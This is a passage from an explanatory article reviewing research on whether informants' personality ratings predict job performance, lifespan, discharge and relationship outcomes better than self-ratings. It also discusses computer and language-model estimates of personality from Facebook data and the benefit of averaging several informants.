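In *A Multirater Perspective on Personality and Performance*, Connelly, McAbee and colleagues (2022) examined why informants predict outcomes better than self-ratings, using military cadets in South Korea. According to the University of Toronto's *Reputation is key to predicting performance*, 455 cadets rated their own personality and three fellow cadets rated each of them. The outcomes were academic results, job performance, helpfulness towards other people and helpfulness towards the organization. Wihler and colleagues report that, across the 20 possible links between five traits and these four outcomes, reputation was related to the outcome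 in 13 and the trait was related to it in only four.

The part everyone agreed on predicted surprisingly little. Wihler and colleagues suggest that the five traits may be too broad to predict specific kinds of performance. Conscientiousness, for instance, combines industriousness with orderliness, and a job may need one much more than the other. In their study, they matched each trait with a kind of performance that should depend on it, such as conscientiousness with dedication to the job. They asked 571 people to rate their own personality and performance, and asked two colleagues of each person to rate the same things. They then compared what all three raters agreed on about personality with what they agreed on about performance. Every trait was substantially related to the matching kind of performance.

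That design can't rule out a shared mistake. If an employee and two colleagues all wrongly believe the employee is excellent, that belief raises both the personality ratings and the performance ratings. The cadet study and this one also differ on which part of a rating matters. Wihler and colleagues describe a study of people's willingness to engage in office politics, in which the trait was related to career success and reputation was not. So the general claim that reputation predicts success better than the shared trait rests mostly on one group of cadets.

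### Informants who already know how well someone performs

A supervisor who is pleased with an employee may rate that employee as hard-working for that reason alone. If the same supervisor also rates the employee's performance, the two ratings will agree even if the supervisor knows nothing about the employee's personality. In *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Big Five Personality Factors* (1994), Mount, Barrick and Strauss had supervisors, colleagues and customers rate 105 sales representatives. All three groups' ratings of conscientiousness and extraversion predicted performance at least as well as the representatives' own ratings. But in some of those correlations, the same supervisor had rated both personality and performance. Connelly and Ones excluded such correlations, so this error can't explain their results.

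Leaving them out doesn't stop performance from affecting personality ratings in other ways. In a dissertation on predicting sales performance, Sitser points out that colleagues see how well someone does the job, so their personality ratings may actually be ratings of performance. Suppose a salesperson wins a large client by luck. The supervisor gives a good review, and colleagues who heard about the client rate the salesperson as diligent. Their ratings will appear to predict the review, even though the lucky win led to both.

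This objection applies less to the acquaintances in Connelly and Hülsheger's study, who had not watched the person work, though they could still have heard about a promotion or a warning. A stronger test would collect informants' ratings before the person starts the job, when there is no performance to hear about.

Performance ratings are a poor measure of how well people perform. Wihler and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis by Brian Hoffman and colleagues of ratings by employees, supervisors, peers and subordinates. Differences in performance accounted for only 3 to 8 percent of the variation in ratings, while the quirks of individual raters accounted for 62 percent and the kind of rater for 19 percent. Studies with a more objective outcome are therefore especially useful.

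### Death, discharge and break-ups

Informants also predict some outcomes that are measured without ratings, such as length of life. In 2015, Joshua Jackson and colleagues reported on 600 people who had joined a study in the 1930s, when they were in their mid-twenties and engaged to be married. Friends had rated their personalities at the time, and the researchers found out who had died by 2013. Men whose friends had considered them conscientious and open lived longer, as did women whose friends had considered them emotionally stable and agreeable. Friends' ratings predicted length of life better than self-ratings did, partly because the researchers could average several friends' ratings for each person.

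Using death records avoids the problem of raters who already know the outcome, since a friend's opinion can't affect the recorded date. However, a friend may have noticed heavy drinking or poor health and rated the person differently because of it. The difference between men and women is harder to interpret, because testing five traits in each sex gives ten chances of finding a link and the sample came from one generation.

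Edna Fiedler, Thomas Oltmanns and Eric Turkheimer reached a similar result in 2004 with about a thousand United States Air Force recruits. At the end of basic training, the recruits and their peers answered questions about traits associated with personality disorders, such as suspicion and impulsiveness. The researchers later checked who had left the service early. Self-reports and peer reports both helped to identify those people, but peer reports were better at it. Early discharge is a recorded event, but superiors often decide on it, and they may be reacting to the same irritating behaviour that peers noticed.

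Connelly and Ones also mention research in which informants' descriptions of people's psychological disorders predicted later problems better than their own descriptions did, especially when the researchers used several informants.

People can have the knowledge they need to predict an outcome and fail to use it. In 1999, Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross asked students, their roommates and their parents to predict how long the students' dating relationships would last. The students were more optimistic and confident than the observers, but their forecasts tended to be less accurate. Yet the students' descriptions of the quality of their relationships did predict whether those relationships would survive. They seem to have known about the problems and ignored them when they looked ahead, much as people who know how rarely others donate still expect to donate themselves. The practical approach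 for researchers is to ask people how things are going now and work out the forecast separately.

Self-ratings do better on some outcomes. Connelly and Ones cite two studies in which self-ratings predicted daily records of people's emotions better than informants' ratings did. This fits Vazire's model, although the records were also self-reports.

### Judgements by computer

A computer can estimate personality from people's online behaviour without asking anyone. In 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used data from 86,220 Facebook users who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. Their program learned which "Likes", the pages and products that users had publicly approved of, went with which questionnaire scores. When they tested it on other users, its estimates correlated at .56 on average with people's self-ratings, compared with .49 for ratings by a Facebook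 friend. The program needed about 10 Likes to match a colleague and 300 to match a spouse.

A computer program agreed with people's self-ratings more closely than their friends did, and news reports concluded that computers judge personality better than friends do. But the program had been trained to predict self-ratings. If tidy people and people who merely think they are tidy like the same pages, the program will rate both groups as tidy, and both ratings will count as accurate. In terms of McAbee and Connelly's model, the program can learn a person's identity as well as their trait, while a friend who sees through a flattering self-image is scored as less accurate. The friends also answered only ten questions, which makes their ratings noisier.

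Youyou and colleagues therefore compared how well the ratings predicted other things, including political attitudes, health and drug use. The computer's estimates usually predicted these better than the friends' ratings did, and for some outcomes better than the self-ratings. This is stronger evidence, but users reported most of these outcomes themselves. Others were activities on Facebook, where a program based on Facebook data has an advantage.

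Later work used people's writing instead of their Likes. In 2024, Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz had the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate Facebook users' personalities from their status updates. The models had no special training for the task, and their ratings correlated with self-ratings at .29 on average. That is about the same as for programs that researchers had trained on such data, and slightly higher than for colleagues, whose ratings correlate with self-ratings at .14 to .24 depending on the trait.

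A program, like a colleague, has information from only one setting, and people choose what to post. Its estimates could still be useful because, like informants' ratings, they contain information that people leave out of a questionnaire. To show this, researchers would need to repeat the work with outcomes such as grades, discharge or lifespan and use the incremental-validity formula to calculate what the program adds to self-ratings. Agreement with self-ratings can't show it, because a program that reproduced them perfectly would add nothing.

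### The gain from averaging several informants

A person can supply only one self-rating, while a researcher can average any number of informants. If a single colleague's rating of conscientiousness correlates at .29 with job performance, and two colleagues correlate with each other at .28, the formula used earlier for three friends gives this correlation for the average of n colleagues:

r = .29 × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × .28))

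| Colleagues | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| 1 | .29 |
| 3 | .40 |
| 5 | .45 |
| 10 | .49 |
| Unlimited | .55 |

Asking a person repeatedly would help much less. Removing random error from self-rated conscientiousness raises its correlation with job performance only from .20 to .23, because the remaining errors are part of how the person sees themselves and recur every time.

Comparing five informants with one self-rating is an unfair test of who knows the person better. The fair comparison is between single raters, as in the first table. But extra raters improve prediction, and going from one colleague to three helps more than going from three to ten.

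Connelly and Ones note that .55 is higher than the correlation of about .50 that earlier research found for tests of general mental ability, usually the best single predictor of job performance. But reaching .55 would take an unlimited number of informants, and five give only .45. The formula also assumes that different colleagues' errors are independent. Colleagues who gossip about one another will share some mistakes, and averaging their ratings doesn't remove those.

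### References for a real job

Informants in research have nothing to gain, but an applicant's referee often wants the applicant to get the job. Mount acknowledges in the University of Iowa's account that applicants won't name anyone who would speak badly of them, and that some informants may not know the applicant well enough. Many employers also refuse to give more than basic facts about former staff. Mount leaves how to overcome these limits to future research.

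Some referees exaggerate and others don't, so how applicants rank depends partly on whom they asked. Wihler and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Cornelius König and colleagues, which found that informants' ratings can also be distorted, though less than self-ratings.

As a rough estimate, if informants' ratings lost about a third of their validity, as self-ratings do when applicants have a reason to fake, a single informant's correlation for conscientiousness would fall from .29 to about .20, still above the .13 or .14 left for self-ratings. The real loss could be larger or smaller, because referees picked by applicants differ from the colleagues in the research, and some researchers chose informants whom an applicant would never have named.

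Interviewers are a poor substitute for people who have known the applicant for years, because they may not have time to see past a good first impression. In a Rotman School of Management article, Connelly says that narcissistic or manipulative people can seem charming for the first 20 or 30 minutes, and that the charm wears off months later.

The Fox School of Business' *How can hiring managers measure the personalities of their job applicants?* summarizes the advice of In-Sue Oh, who led the second of the two meta-analyses. Oh recommends letters of recommendation for outside applicants and peer evaluations for promotions, and mentions social media traces as a less common source. Peer evaluations have the strongest case of the three, since an employer, like the researchers who studied the cadets, can ask several peers without letting the candidate choose them. However, peers competing for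 the same promotion have reasons to be unfair, and letters of recommendation rarely answer the same questions about every applicant.
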